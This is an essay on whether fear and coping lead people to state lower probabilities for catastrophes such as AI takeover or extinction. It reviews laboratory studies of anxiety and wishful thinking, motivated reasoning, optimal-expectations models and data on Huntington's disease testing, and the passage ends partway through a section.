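# Low Stated Probabilities of Catastrophe as a Way of Coping with Fear

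## Stated probabilities, fear and coping

A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely an event is, and it may differ from what the person believes. Psychologists who study risk have long known that feelings affect these numbers, but most of their work concerns fear that makes a danger seem more likely than it is. Fear may also sometimes lower the number, because a high probability of disaster is hard to live with. This possibility is less studied, and it matters most for dangers with no track record to check an estimate against, such as nuclear war between great powers, extreme climate change or, more recently, the prospect that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower most of humanity.

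Suppose two people both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent. An economist has read the main arguments over several years, has debated people who think the risk is high, and has concluded that the scenario needs too many unlikely steps. Her neighbour has read one alarming newspaper article, slept badly, and says "1 percent" at dinner because he wants to change the subject. The economist holds a confident low expectation, meaning a low stated probability that rests on reasons and would survive full engagement with the opposing case. The neighbour may be giving an avoidance-driven estimate, one that would be higher if the threat were not distressing to think about. Or he may have sensible reasons for finding the article silly and be bored with it. A listener cannot tell these cases apart from the number alone. An avoidance-driven estimate can also be accurate, as the neighbour's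 would be if the true risk is about 1 percent.

### From evidence to a reported number

The neighbour's distress could interfere with any of the steps between the evidence and the probability he states. He can avoid evidence by leaving the next article unopened. If he does open it, he can skim the argument and linger on the paragraph where the journalist quotes a sceptic. When he then forms a belief, he can hold the frightening argument to a stricter standard than the reassuring one. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means steering one's reasoning toward a wanted conclusion as far as one can still believe it given the evidence.

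Once the neighbour has the belief, it produces a feeling. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes anticipatory emotions, which a person feels now when thinking of a risk, from anticipated emotions, which the person expects to feel once the outcome arrives. Human extinction involves almost no anticipated emotion, since nobody would be left to feel regret, so the neighbour mainly feels anticipatory dread, which is present distress at expecting a future harm. He can dull the dread and leave the belief alone, or he can weaken the belief that produces it. The paper's model allows for the second course, because in it feelings affect a person's assessment of a risk and that assessment affects feelings.

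The last step is reporting the probability. The neighbour may privately think the chance is one in ten but say 1 percent because the smaller figure ends the conversation. Or he may have no settled belief and use "1 percent" to mean "very unlikely".

Defensive minimization means judging a threat less likely or less serious than one's evidence warrants because this relieves distress. In principle, an observer who knows what evidence the person has could detect this error. But a defence can also act earlier, by affecting which evidence the person gathers, and then there is no such error to detect. A man who has read only reassuring material and concludes that the risk is low has reasoned correctly from the evidence he has.

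### Questions that nobody can score

In most forecasting, stating a low probability for comfort makes a forecaster's record worse. If she calls rain unlikely because she has planned a picnic, and keeps making forecasts this way, her record will show the bias after a month. Forecasting tournaments add to the penalty with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who cares only about her expected score does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

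That result depends on when the score arrives. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that every payment scheme of this honest kind stops rewarding honesty if forecasters value early money above late money and the organisers pay them when the event occurs. A small calculation makes the mechanism visible. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability *p* and report *q*. She receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it does not. When both payments fall on the same day, her expected payment is highest at *q* = *p*. Now let the payment for "yes" come at once and the payment for "no" come only at a distant deadline, so that it keeps just a fraction *d* of its value to her. Her best report becomes

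*q* = *p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)).

If she believes the probability is 10 percent and a late reward is worth half as much to her, her best report is about 18 percent. Real forecasters notice this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a participant in the top 1 percent of one platform, who said that a "yes" on an antitrust question would earn him many points, while a "no" could come only in five years, when he probably would not care.

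Extinction reverses the distortion. Nobody would be alive to collect the payment for "yes", so only the payment for "no" matters, and it is largest at *q* = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. A tournament that paid for extinction forecasts in the usual way would give every forecaster a financial incentive to say zero, even without fear.

Forecasters therefore can't be graded on questions about human extinction, because the answer will come too late or never. A wrong number has almost no consequences for the forecaster except social ones. Colleagues may think her an alarmist or a fool as soon as she states it, whatever eventually happens. The lack of scoring lets a comforting error last, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to make one, and it lets estimates that are too high last just as easily.

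The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on questions that have resolved) about threats to humanity. Because forecasts of extinction can't yet be checked against outcomes, it also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the fifth who did it worst put it at 7 percent. The corresponding figures for experts were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper infers that the people who best understood others' views, and so plausibly their opponents' arguments, gave lower probabilities.

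If that is right, it is weak evidence against the idea that people give low figures out of avoidance. Somebody who cannot bear to think about extinction should be bad at saying what worried people believe. But if most participants gave low figures, a person who also gave one would predict the others well by assuming they resembled her. Any bias the group shared would raise her score in the same way.

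### How feeling raises an estimate

Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) argue in *The affect heuristic* that people judge complex things by consulting their affect, meaning their overall good or bad feeling about them, because this is easier than weighing pros and cons. People judge dreaded hazards, such as those linked to cancer, to be riskier than less dreaded causes of death. They also tend to judge that activities with high benefits have low risks, and vice versa, although actual risks and benefits tend to rise together if they are related at all. An experiment by Finucane and others suggests that both judgments come from affect. When people received information about only a technology's risk, their judgments of its benefit also changed, and information about its benefit changed their judgments of its risk. Time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened the pattern.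 Expertise does not remove the influence of affect. Members of the British Toxicological Society rated 30 chemical items from bad to good, then judged the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The risk ratings should all have been low at such doses, but 95 of 97 toxicologists gave higher risks to the items they had rated worse.

Loewenstein and colleagues go further and argue that feelings about a risk can conflict with a person's own assessment of it, and often override it. Feelings respond to how vividly a person can picture the outcome and hardly at all to its probability, so a dreaded event can frighten someone about as much at one chance in ten million as at one in ten thousand. Feelings also affect the assessment itself. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky that they review, people who had read sad newspaper articles gave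 higher risk estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones. Other studies in the review found that fearful people make more pessimistic risk judgments and that anxious people read ambiguous situations as threatening. On this evidence, the neighbour should give a higher number after his bad night than he would have given the day before.

The affect heuristic can lower people's estimates of risk when they like something. Someone who enjoys a technology will tend to judge its risks low, and this doesn't require fear.

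### How coping could lower one

In both of these accounts, people treat an unpleasant feeling as evidence of danger. But people also want to get rid of unpleasant feelings, and one way to do that is to think the danger is smaller. Both pressures can act on the same person at once, so it is not obvious in advance whether the feeling will raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

The theory behind the downward push comes from research on stress. Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986), in *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter*, define coping as a person's changing efforts, in thought and action, to manage demands they judge to be taxing or beyond their resources. Problem-focused coping is meant to change the situation, and emotion-focused coping is meant to regulate the distress. The definition deliberately leaves open whether an effort succeeds or is good for the person, so calling a low probability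 a way of coping is not in itself a criticism. They interviewed 75 married couples in California five times each about the most stressful event of the previous week. Their questionnaire included a strategy they call distancing, with items such as "refused to think about it too much" and "tried to forget the whole thing".

Lazarus (1993), in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, describes emotion-focused coping as changing only how one attends to or interprets a threat. He explains that it works because a threat reinterpreted as harmless is no longer a reason for stress. In the 1960s, he and his colleagues tested this by playing people a short commentary before showing them distressing films, including a safety film in which a circular saw drives a board through a worker. One commentary described the accidents as staged, and another invited viewers to watch with detachment, as instruction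 in workshop safety. Both markedly lowered reported distress, heart rate and skin conductance compared with no commentary, while a commentary that dwelt on the pain raised them.

So a belief that plays down a harm calms people, at least when an experimenter supplies it. The film experiments do not show that frightened people form such beliefs unprompted, and the participants were not estimating probabilities.

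The theory does predict when to expect the attempt. In the findings that Lazarus summarises, people rely mainly on problem-focused coping when they judge that they can change a situation, and mainly on emotion-focused coping when they judge that they cannot. He gives the example of a student who has handed in an exam and can only wait for the grade, and who does well to put it out of mind. If she distances herself in the same way a month before the exam, she feels just as much better, but she stops studying and fails. Most people can see nothing to do about an AI catastrophe, so for them it resembles the wait for the grade and is a natural candidate for emotion-focused coping. But the findings concern problems such as couples' quarrels and work troubles, which are very different from the end of humanity, and experiments are needed to test whether people cope by lowering their estimates.

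### Three kinds of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who grew up under apartheid, wanted to know how decent people live beside cruelty they know about. In the preface to *States of Denial* (2001), he recalls sensing as a boy that something was deeply wrong but being unable to stay permanently aware of it; the awareness switched off without his deciding anything. He distinguishes three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people reject the facts. In interpretive denial, they admit that something is happening but give it a milder meaning. In implicatory denial, they accept the facts and their usual meaning but reject the implications, so they grant that a threat is real and live as if nothing followed from it.

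Cohen met all of these after he helped to document the torture of Palestinian detainees in Israel. Some officials and commentators replied that it did not happen. Others conceded that something happened but objected to the word "torture". Other people disputed neither the facts nor the word, but said that nothing could be done before a political settlement and asked not to hear about it all the time.

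Writers on climate change have adopted the scheme. Quartz's *the three types of climate change denial* classes the claim that warming is only a natural fluctuation as interpretive denial. Skeptical Science, a website on climate science, gives a neater example of it: a provincial government that advertises falling emissions per barrel of oil while its total emissions rise. In *Implicatory denial*, Norgaard (2017), a sociologist who studied this form of denial in Norway, attributes much of it to guilt, fear and hopelessness.

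Literal denial lowers a stated probability, interpretive denial lowers it under some wordings of the question, and implicatory denial need not lower it at all. Suppose someone's evidence supports a 20 percent chance that AI systems will end up making the decisions that matter, with people unable to take them back. If he denies this literally, his stated probability has to fall, perhaps to 1 percent. If he denies it interpretively, he still gives the handover a 20 percent chance but regards it as a change of management, so he answers 1 percent when asked about "catastrophe" and 20 percent when asked about "loss of human control". (Some people sincerely think such a handover would be no disaster, which is an opinion about value, not denial.) If his denial is implicatory, he says 20 percent under either wording but changes nothing in how he feels, votes or plans.

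Three responses to fear are easy to confuse. Suppose a neighbour says at dinner that the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent. He may have come to believe that figure, in which case he would also give it in private. He may have lowered the figure he reports without changing his belief, in which case his private figure would be different. In the third case, a person's belief and report both stay the same, but he feels little about the threat or does nothing about it. If frightened people write down smaller probabilities in an experiment, either their beliefs or only their reports may have changed, and telling which requires a further measure, such as a choice with real consequences for them. If people in a study feel little about a threat or do nothing about it, their probabilities may or may not have changed.

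Fear and stated probability can also diverge in the opposite direction. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people with anxiety disorders typically know there is little to fear but are afraid anyway. A survey that collected only probabilities would count a man as worried if he put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, even if he felt no fear.

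## Experiments in which fear lowers a judged probability

To show that fear lowers a judged probability, an experimenter has to know the right answer and control which answer is frightening. Lazarus's film viewers had nothing to judge that could be right or wrong. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants that met both conditions. It defines wishful thinking as self-deception that comes from a desire to feel better about the future.

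### Striped patches and electric shocks

In the first experiment, 60 people came one at a time to a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. Each wore an electrode on one wrist and tried shocks until the experimenters found a strength that the participant rated 7 to 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10. A patch of stripes, tilted slightly to the left or right, then flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds. The participant pressed a key to indicate the direction and stated a confidence between 50 and 100 percent, with money at stake for accuracy.

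Participants knew beforehand which direction of tilt was dangerous. If the stripes actually tilted that way, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, and if they tilted the other way, there was no shock. The dangerous direction changed during the session, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce the result. The participant's answer did not affect the chance of a shock, so mistaking a dangerous pattern for a safe one brought no benefit except perhaps a few calmer seconds.

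Participants correctly identified 72.3 percent of the safe patterns and 68.6 percent of the dangerous ones. Their confidence also leaned toward safety. Dangerous patterns made up half the trials, but the average probability participants gave for having just seen one was 48.57 percent.

The other experiments ran online, with a loss of money instead of the shock. The effect appeared every time, though its size varied considerably.

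| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Accuracy gap between safe and threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | about 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one striped patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | about 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tendency of eight patches | Loss of £1 | about 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | Loss of £1 | about 8.5 points |
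| 5 | 600, half of them facing losses | Tilt of one striped patch | Loss of £0.50 | about 14 points |

Across the first four experiments, participants' accuracy was 78.1 percent for safe patterns and 69.8 percent for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the threat reduced their accuracy above chance by almost a third.

The team also ran neutral trials, in which participants could lose nothing, and accuracy there fell between accuracy on safe patterns and accuracy on threatening ones. This order suggests a leaning towards the answer "safe", which helps on safe patterns and hurts on threatening ones, rather than distraction by fear, which should only hurt. A mistaken belief that their answers caused the losses does not seem to explain the bias either. When the team asked participants afterwards, 81 percent knew that this was false, and their bias was about as large as that of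 the rest (8.3 points against 9.7, a difference well within chance).

The fifth experiment tested whether people believe whatever they would like to be true. Half of the participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time a certain pattern appeared. The other half gained £0.50 each time, so over 32 trials both groups could expect to end with £8. The people facing losses reported more anxiety and underreported the costly pattern. The people hoping for gains did not overreport the lucky pattern, and instead showed a bias of about 5 points against reporting it. This was possibly a form of insurance, since people who deny seeing a lucky pattern collect the accuracy bonus when they miss out on the gain. Both groups wished for a good outcome, so the difference between them points to anxiety about the bad one.

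### Paying people to be right

Economists who model comforting beliefs as a choice expect the bias to shrink when mistakes cost more. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments they became neither more accurate nor less biased. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 points with a bonus of £8. The team estimates that the bias in that experiment cost a participant about £0.87 in expected earnings on the high-bonus trials, or roughly ten minutes' pay on the recruitment platform.

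Because the patches disappeared after 150 milliseconds, participants could not improve their answers by looking longer. The fourth experiment therefore used a task in which effort could improve accuracy. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and they could count them. The 9 percent who said they always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed no significant bias. The higher bonus reduced the bias among the 38 percent who sometimes counted but had no effect among those who never counted.

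Money reduced the bias only where it led people to get better evidence. This fits the results of all four experiments, in which the bias grew as the patterns became harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest.

Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. If this holds more widely, the prospect of extinction may not distort judgment more than the prospect of a lesser disaster, even though people dread extinction more.

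These are small shifts in judgments about things that happened a moment ago. A man who would say 20 percent if he were calm, but says 1 percent because he is frightened, has moved much further than the point and a half by which average beliefs moved in Amsterdam. The team warns that the effect sizes depend heavily on context and are a poor guide to any particular application. They did find that the tendency is a fairly stable trait, since a participant's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with the bias in the other half. An earlier working-paper version, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2022), compared this trait with beliefs outside the laboratory and found a tentative link with belief in an afterlife. It found no link with worry about climate change, so the people who misread threatening patterns most were not noticeably calmer about a large and distant threat.

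### Unwelcome medical results

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews two experiments, by different combinations of Ditto, Jemmott, Darley and Croyle, in which participants were tested for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those told that they had the deficiency rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those told that they did not. Doubting the test lowers the judged probability of having the condition, while rating the condition as less serious lowers only the expected harm.

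*Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, from Decision Science News, describes a related experiment by Ditto and Lopez. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that could never change colour. Some believed that a green strip meant illness and others that it meant health. Those who thought green meant health waited longer before they accepted that the strip would not change. Both groups had the same evidence, but participants held the unwelcome conclusion to a stricter standard.

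Kunda raises an objection to the enzyme experiments that applies to much of this field. Students tend to believe that they are healthier than average, so a student who feels healthy and is told she has a deficiency has some reason to doubt the test even if the news does not frighten her. One of Kunda's own experiments comes closer to separating fear from prior belief. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, or among women when the article described the danger as minor.

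Reassurance from other people can reduce concern about a health threat. In *Coping With Health Threat*, Croyle and Hunt (1991) told students that they had an enzyme deficiency while a supposed fellow student, who worked for the experimenters, was present. The students were significantly less concerned when this person made light of the deficiency. Croyle also studied real risk factors, writing of a "biased appraisal" of high blood pressure and, with a colleague, of "defensive processing" of borderline-high cholesterol. In *Appraisal of Health Threats* (Croyle, 1992), he reviews this research and concludes that it supports Lazarus and Folkman's coping theory but better fits a rival theory of how people regulate their response to illness. He regards biased appraisal, combined with comparing oneself to others, as a highly adaptive way to keep one's emotional balance.

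People who dismiss a test result may also be right to do so. In the interview study *This is going to be a nice-to-know, not a need-to-know*, relatives of people with type 1 diabetes had tested positive for a single antibody linked to the disease. Many said that the result was not serious and that they were not in the real risk group. The researchers suggest that the relatives may have misunderstood what they heard, or that staff may have presented the result as minor. The relatives said that several antibodies would have worried them more, which is a sensible distinction and consistent with their not avoiding the subject.

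### Why a wanted conclusion needs a justification

Wishes have a limited effect on belief. Otherwise, the Amsterdam participants would have denied seeing any dangerous pattern, and nobody would ever accept a bad diagnosis. Kunda explains that people who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and rules without noticing that the search is one-sided, and they draw the conclusion if they find enough. They believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

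In much of her evidence, people moved only part of the way towards the conclusion they wanted. In one experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech were less opposed to such a law than a control group, but they still opposed it. In another, experimenters persuaded extraverts that introversion leads to success, and the extraverts then described themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts. People also need suitable information to reach the conclusion they want. They generally like a stranger better if they expect to go on a date with that person, but men who knew only a woman's taste in food, colours and the like showed no such effect, apparently because these facts gave them no basis for a favourable impression.

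Informed people disagree widely about the risk of human extinction, the arguments have many steps, and no past case settles whether the steps hold. Someone who wants to say 1 percent can find a respected scientist who agrees and a step in the argument that looks weak, and then sincerely hold that opinion. In the dot task, he could have checked his answer by counting. Reading more about AI may make him better informed without settling the question, so even a strong wish to be accurate might not help him much. Kunda suspects that such a wish could make the bias worse, because a person who expects an error to have serious consequences may work harder to justify what he already wants to believe. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this. Engelmann and colleagues later found no sign that higher bonuses increased the bias, but their participants were judging striped patches, which leave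 much less room for argument than extinction does.

Ambiguity can raise an estimate as well as lower it. *Making non-emergent abnormal results actionable* describes people who had received abnormal results at two health examination centres in China. One man thought little of his high blood lipids because everybody in his office had them. Another looked up an unclear liver result and found ten possible diseases, including cancer; he said that the internet had scared him, not the number. Unclear evidence can comfort or alarm, and much depends on where a person looks. Kunda's constraint therefore implies that extinction estimates are easy to bend, but not which way a given person will bend them.

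### Weak and disputed effects

Researchers had looked for wishful thinking long before the shock experiments, with mixed results. In a classic design, participants guess whether the next card from a pack will be a marked one that wins or loses them something. In 1951, Marks found that children expected a picture card more often when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one, although they knew how many picture cards the pack contained. According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis of such studies by Krizan and Windschitl found that desire influences which outcome people predict, but found no evidence that it influences their confidence or the probabilities they state.

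That distinction matters for any survey that asks for a percentage. Kunda suggests that a person can keep the same percentage but interpret it differently, so that 60 percent becomes "somewhat likely" if she wants the event and "slightly likely" if she doesn't. In one study she cites, people who had put more effort into preparing for a test gave higher ratings on a six-point scale of how likely they were to have to take it, but gave no higher percentages for people in their situation. A frightened survey respondent might likewise call a catastrophe "very unlikely" but write down the same number as a calm one. Engelmann and colleagues did find a shift in stated percentages in their shock experiment. They attribute the earlier failures to laboratory studies having almost always offered gains. Their fifth experiment supports this explanation, but it measured only whether answers were right or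 wrong.

The best-known evidence that people underrate their own dangers comes from surveys in which most respondents say they are less likely than the average person to fall ill or have an accident. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that this pattern can appear even when nobody is biased. Suppose that a disease will strike 5 people in a group of 100, and that everyone knows who will get it. A researcher asks each person to compare their risk with the group's average, from −3 (far lower) to +3 (far higher). The 95 who will stay healthy correctly answer −3, and the other 5 correctly answer +3. The average answer is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism. This happens because the 5 people's risk is much further above the average than the healthy people's risk is below it, but the scale limits both groups to a difference of 3 points.

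Even if some unrealistic optimism survives this criticism, it is only loosely connected to extinction. It consists of feeling safer than other people, and it is hard to feel that way about an event that would kill everyone.

Sharot and colleagues asked participants to estimate their own chance of suffering various misfortunes, told them the true average, and asked again. Participants changed their answers more when the average was better than their own estimate than when it was worse, as if they discounted bad news. Critics, including Harris and Hahn, replied that an unbiased person can show the same pattern. For example, a woman might think that the average risk of some illness is 30 percent and that her own is 10 percent because of her healthy habits. She then learns that the average is 20 percent. The experimenter counts this as bad news because 20 is more than 10. But the illness is rarer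 than she thought, so if she makes the same allowance for her habits, her own estimate should fall to about 6 percent. The experimenter would then treat her reasonable correction as a failure to accept bad news. In 2022, Burton, Harris and colleagues reported the same asymmetry for life events that are neither good nor bad, where people have no outcome to wish for.

The Amsterdam design avoids both criticisms because the experimenters chose at random which pattern was threatening, and the true answer was on the screen. The surveys and the updating studies lack such control and add little to the case that fear lowers estimates.

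### Bracing for an answer

People sometimes expect the worst so that bad news will hurt less. Psychologists call this bracing, or defensive pessimism when it is a habit. Bracing tends to appear as people get closer to learning the outcome. In 1990s research by James Shepperd and colleagues, students predicted optimistic exam scores a month ahead and pessimistic ones just before they learned their marks.

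Engelmann and colleagues treat bracing as working against wishful thinking, so their results show only which was stronger on average. Some participants leaned towards the threatening answer. Participants who agreed more with statements such as "I often start out expecting the worst" showed somewhat less wishful thinking, though the link was reliable only after the team excluded people who had found the instructions difficult.

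Expecting the worst reduces disappointment when a bad outcome arrives, as when a student who expected to fail does fail. Human extinction would leave nobody to be disappointed, so people have much less reason to brace for it, but they want to escape present dread just as much. If both motives shape stated probabilities, people should lower their estimates more for extinction than for a danger whose outcome they will live to see, such as losing their job to a machine next year.

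The contrast is less sharp for a catastrophe with survivors. People who live on under AI systems they can no longer control could be bitterly disappointed, so they have a reason to brace for it. Someone who expects such systems within three years may also feel closer to learning the outcome than someone who expects them in 2080, and bracing would then raise the first person's estimate. But a person who expects powerful AI soon may also have ordinary reasons for a higher estimate, so a survey that found this pattern could not establish that bracing caused it. Engelmann and colleagues propose that future experiments vary the length of the wait. In theirs, participants waited at most about eight seconds to learn whether the shock or the loss would come.

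## Why a comforting belief can pay

The Amsterdam participants could gain only a little calm by misreading a threatening pattern. Some economists have asked when that kind of calm is worth the mistakes that a wrong belief will sometimes cause. In their models, dreading future harm makes a person worse off, and the person can reduce the dread by expecting less harm.

### Workers in dangerous jobs

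George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of this kind in 1982. Suppose a man takes a well-paid job at a plant that he knows to be dangerous. He would otherwise go to work afraid every morning, so he comes to believe that the plant is safe. When someone later offers him protective equipment at a reasonable price, he doesn't buy it, because he no longer thinks he needs it. Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) describes the model as one in which workers pick the beliefs that minimise their discomfort from fear, and understand when they choose an industry that they will do this later.

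Workers in dangerous industries do not seem to deny the danger altogether. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate, starting at 24 percent in the safest industries. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier study that also found a positive correlation between the risks workers perceived and the actual risks of their industry. Workers could still be partly in denial, because a logger who thinks his very dangerous job is only fairly dangerous will still rate it as more dangerous than office work.

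### What the belief maximises

Brunnermeier and Parker extend the idea from dangerous jobs to decisions in general. In their simplest case, a person makes a decision in the first period and lives with the result in the second. In the first period she enjoys or dreads what she believes will happen, but the result depends on the true probabilities. Her "optimal expectations" are the beliefs that maximize her average well-being over both periods.

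An investor has to act on her beliefs, which keeps her from believing whatever is most pleasant. She cannot enjoy the thought of being rich tomorrow and also save today as if she will be poor. If she overrates her investments, she is happier while she waits, but she also invests too much.

A little optimism does her almost no harm. Accurate beliefs would lead her to the best available choice, and a choice slightly to one side of it is nearly as good, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill takes a walker down very little. The gain in pleasant anticipation, however, grows in proportion to the optimism, even when the optimism is slight. In most situations, then, the best belief is somewhat too optimistic. Larger distortions lead to larger mistakes, and at some point the harm from more optimism outweighs the added comfort.

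In the model, people also cannot believe that an impossible event might happen, so nobody can expect to win a lottery without holding a ticket. They can treat a possible event as impossible, however, so a person may state a probability of zero for a catastrophe that could happen.

Brunnermeier and Parker think people form their beliefs through an unconscious, hard-wired process and do not know that the beliefs are biased. They suggest that people may start out optimistic and question their optimism more carefully when more is at stake. They point to experiments in which people report optimistic probabilities particularly when the reports do not affect their pay. The Amsterdam experiments do not fit this explanation well, because higher bonuses mostly failed to reduce the bias.

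### A simplified version

The trade-off fits into one line of algebra. The version here is an illustration, much simpler than the published models. Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p* for some catastrophe, and a person believes *q* instead. Dread costs him *D* times *q*, so it grows with the probability he believes. Being wrong costs him (*k*/2)(*p* − *q*)², where *k* measures how much errors hurt him. His total cost is

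*Dq* + (*k*/2)(*p* − *q*)².

If he lowers *q* slightly, he saves dread at the rate *D* and adds error costs at the rate *k*(*p* − *q*). He does best where the two are equal, which gives

*q* = *p* − *D*/*k*.

A probability cannot be negative, so when *D*/*k* is larger than *p*, he settles at zero.

Suppose the evidence supports 10 percent, so *p* = 0.10, and let *D* = 0.4. With *k* = 5, he believes 2 percent. Lowering his belief from 10 to 9 percent reduces dread by 0.004 and adds only 0.00025 in harm from error. Lowering it from 3 to 2 percent reduces dread by the same amount but adds 0.00375 in harm. Going down to 1 percent would add 0.00425, more than the dread it would remove, so he stops at 2 percent. If errors hurt him twice as much, with *k* = 10, he believes 6 percent. With *k* = 4, he believes zero.

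Scoring raises *k*. A forecaster who believes *p* but reports *q* can expect a Brier score that is worse by exactly (*p* − *q*)², so a tournament that pays for accuracy imposes the error cost in the formula, and the more it pays, the larger *k* becomes. *k* is also larger when the person could do something useful with an accurate belief, like the student a month before her exam. Clear evidence can raise it too, since someone who disbelieves clear evidence has to keep explaining it away. (Brunnermeier and Parker leave this last cost out of their basic model, but mention it as a possible extension.)

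All of these are weak for one person's view of human extinction. Nobody will score the forecast, the evidence is open to dispute, and one voter who raises his estimate from 2 to 10 percent makes almost no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. Still, *k* is not quite zero, because a man who gives a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead in twenty years has some reason to put less into his pension and travel sooner.

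The size of the shift depends on *D*/*k*, so a small *k* alone does not produce denial. Someone who hardly ever thinks about extinction feels little dread, so his *D* is small too. If *D* and *k* both shrink to a hundredth of their earlier values, he still ends up at 2 percent, but if only *D* shrinks, he ends up very close to 10 percent. The account therefore applies best to people who find the subject painful and can do nothing about it.

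The formula also subtracts the same number of percentage points from any estimate that stays above the floor. With *D* = 0.4 and *k* = 5, it subtracts 8 points, so 10 percent becomes 2 and 50 percent becomes 42. On these numbers, dread could hide a modest risk almost entirely, but a person with good evidence of a large one would still be visibly alarmed.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

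Testing this requires a frightening event whose probability an outsider can estimate, such as developing Huntington's disease. This fatal inherited brain disorder usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes involuntary movements, cognitive decline and psychiatric problems. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the altered gene, and everyone who inherits it will develop the disease if they live long enough. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show who carries the gene. The test costs $200 to $300, and counselling may double the bill. There is no cure, but knowing the result could help a person plan work, children and retirement.

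Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not been tested when they joined the study. Over ten years about 7 percent took the test, including about 5 percent who took it before they showed any signs of the disease. Money and time do not seem to have been the main obstacles. When asked why they had not taken the test, 20 percent of participants said its financial cost was an important reason and 8 percent said the time it took was, while 60 percent said they preferred living with uncertainty. A 2011 working-paper version estimated that a free test would raise uptake only from 5 to 10 percent.

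About every nine months, an investigator examined each participant for signs of the disease and did not disclose the assessment. Participants separately rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought they were to carry the gene. Those with few signs answered about 40 percent on average. As the signs became stronger and the actual chance approached 100 percent, the average answer rose to only just over 50 percent. Among untested people with unmistakable signs, whose actual chance was above 99 percent, the average answer was 52 percent, and 11 percent of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

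The untested participants probably believed the optimistic numbers they gave the interviewer, because they behaved accordingly. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given year as people who knew they did not, and they were also more likely to divorce and to make major changes to their finances and recreation. Untested people behaved like those who knew they did not carry the gene. This was true even of those with more than a 90 percent chance of carrying it, except that they were slightly more likely to retire.

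Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of optimal expectations in which an untested person can believe what she likes, but a tested person has to believe the result. The test therefore takes away the option of thinking herself healthy, which she values. The model also explains why testing becomes more common as signs appear, because the more likely a woman is to be ill, the more she stands to lose by planning for a long, healthy life.

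A person who feels no dread might also plan as if she were healthy, if retiring too early by mistake were much worse than retiring too late. Oster and colleagues calculate that it would have to be at least nine times worse to explain the behavior of people with a 90 percent chance of Huntington's. They asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and asked the same about having children. The answers were fairly evenly split. This is weak evidence against the explanation without dread, because the survey did not ask how much worse one mistake would be than the other, and few of the respondents can have faced anything like Huntington's.

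### Damage to the brain as a rival explanation

Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, propose that the disease itself may cause much of the optimism. Some people with brain damage cannot recognise their own disability, a condition called anosognosia. In the classic cases, patients paralysed on one side say they are fine. Huntington's disease damages brain regions that researchers have linked to this condition. Studies they review found that patients underestimate their own impairments but can judge other people's accurately. Another study followed people who already knew they carried the gene, and half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them when they began.

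This explanation fits two findings that count against optimal expectations. In Oster and colleagues' model, people abandon a belief of zero risk once their risk is high enough, so the share who say "no chance" should never grow as the signs get worse. In the data, that share is largest among people with the most visible signs. The model also implies that beliefs should eventually rise with the risk, but participants' beliefs barely moved.

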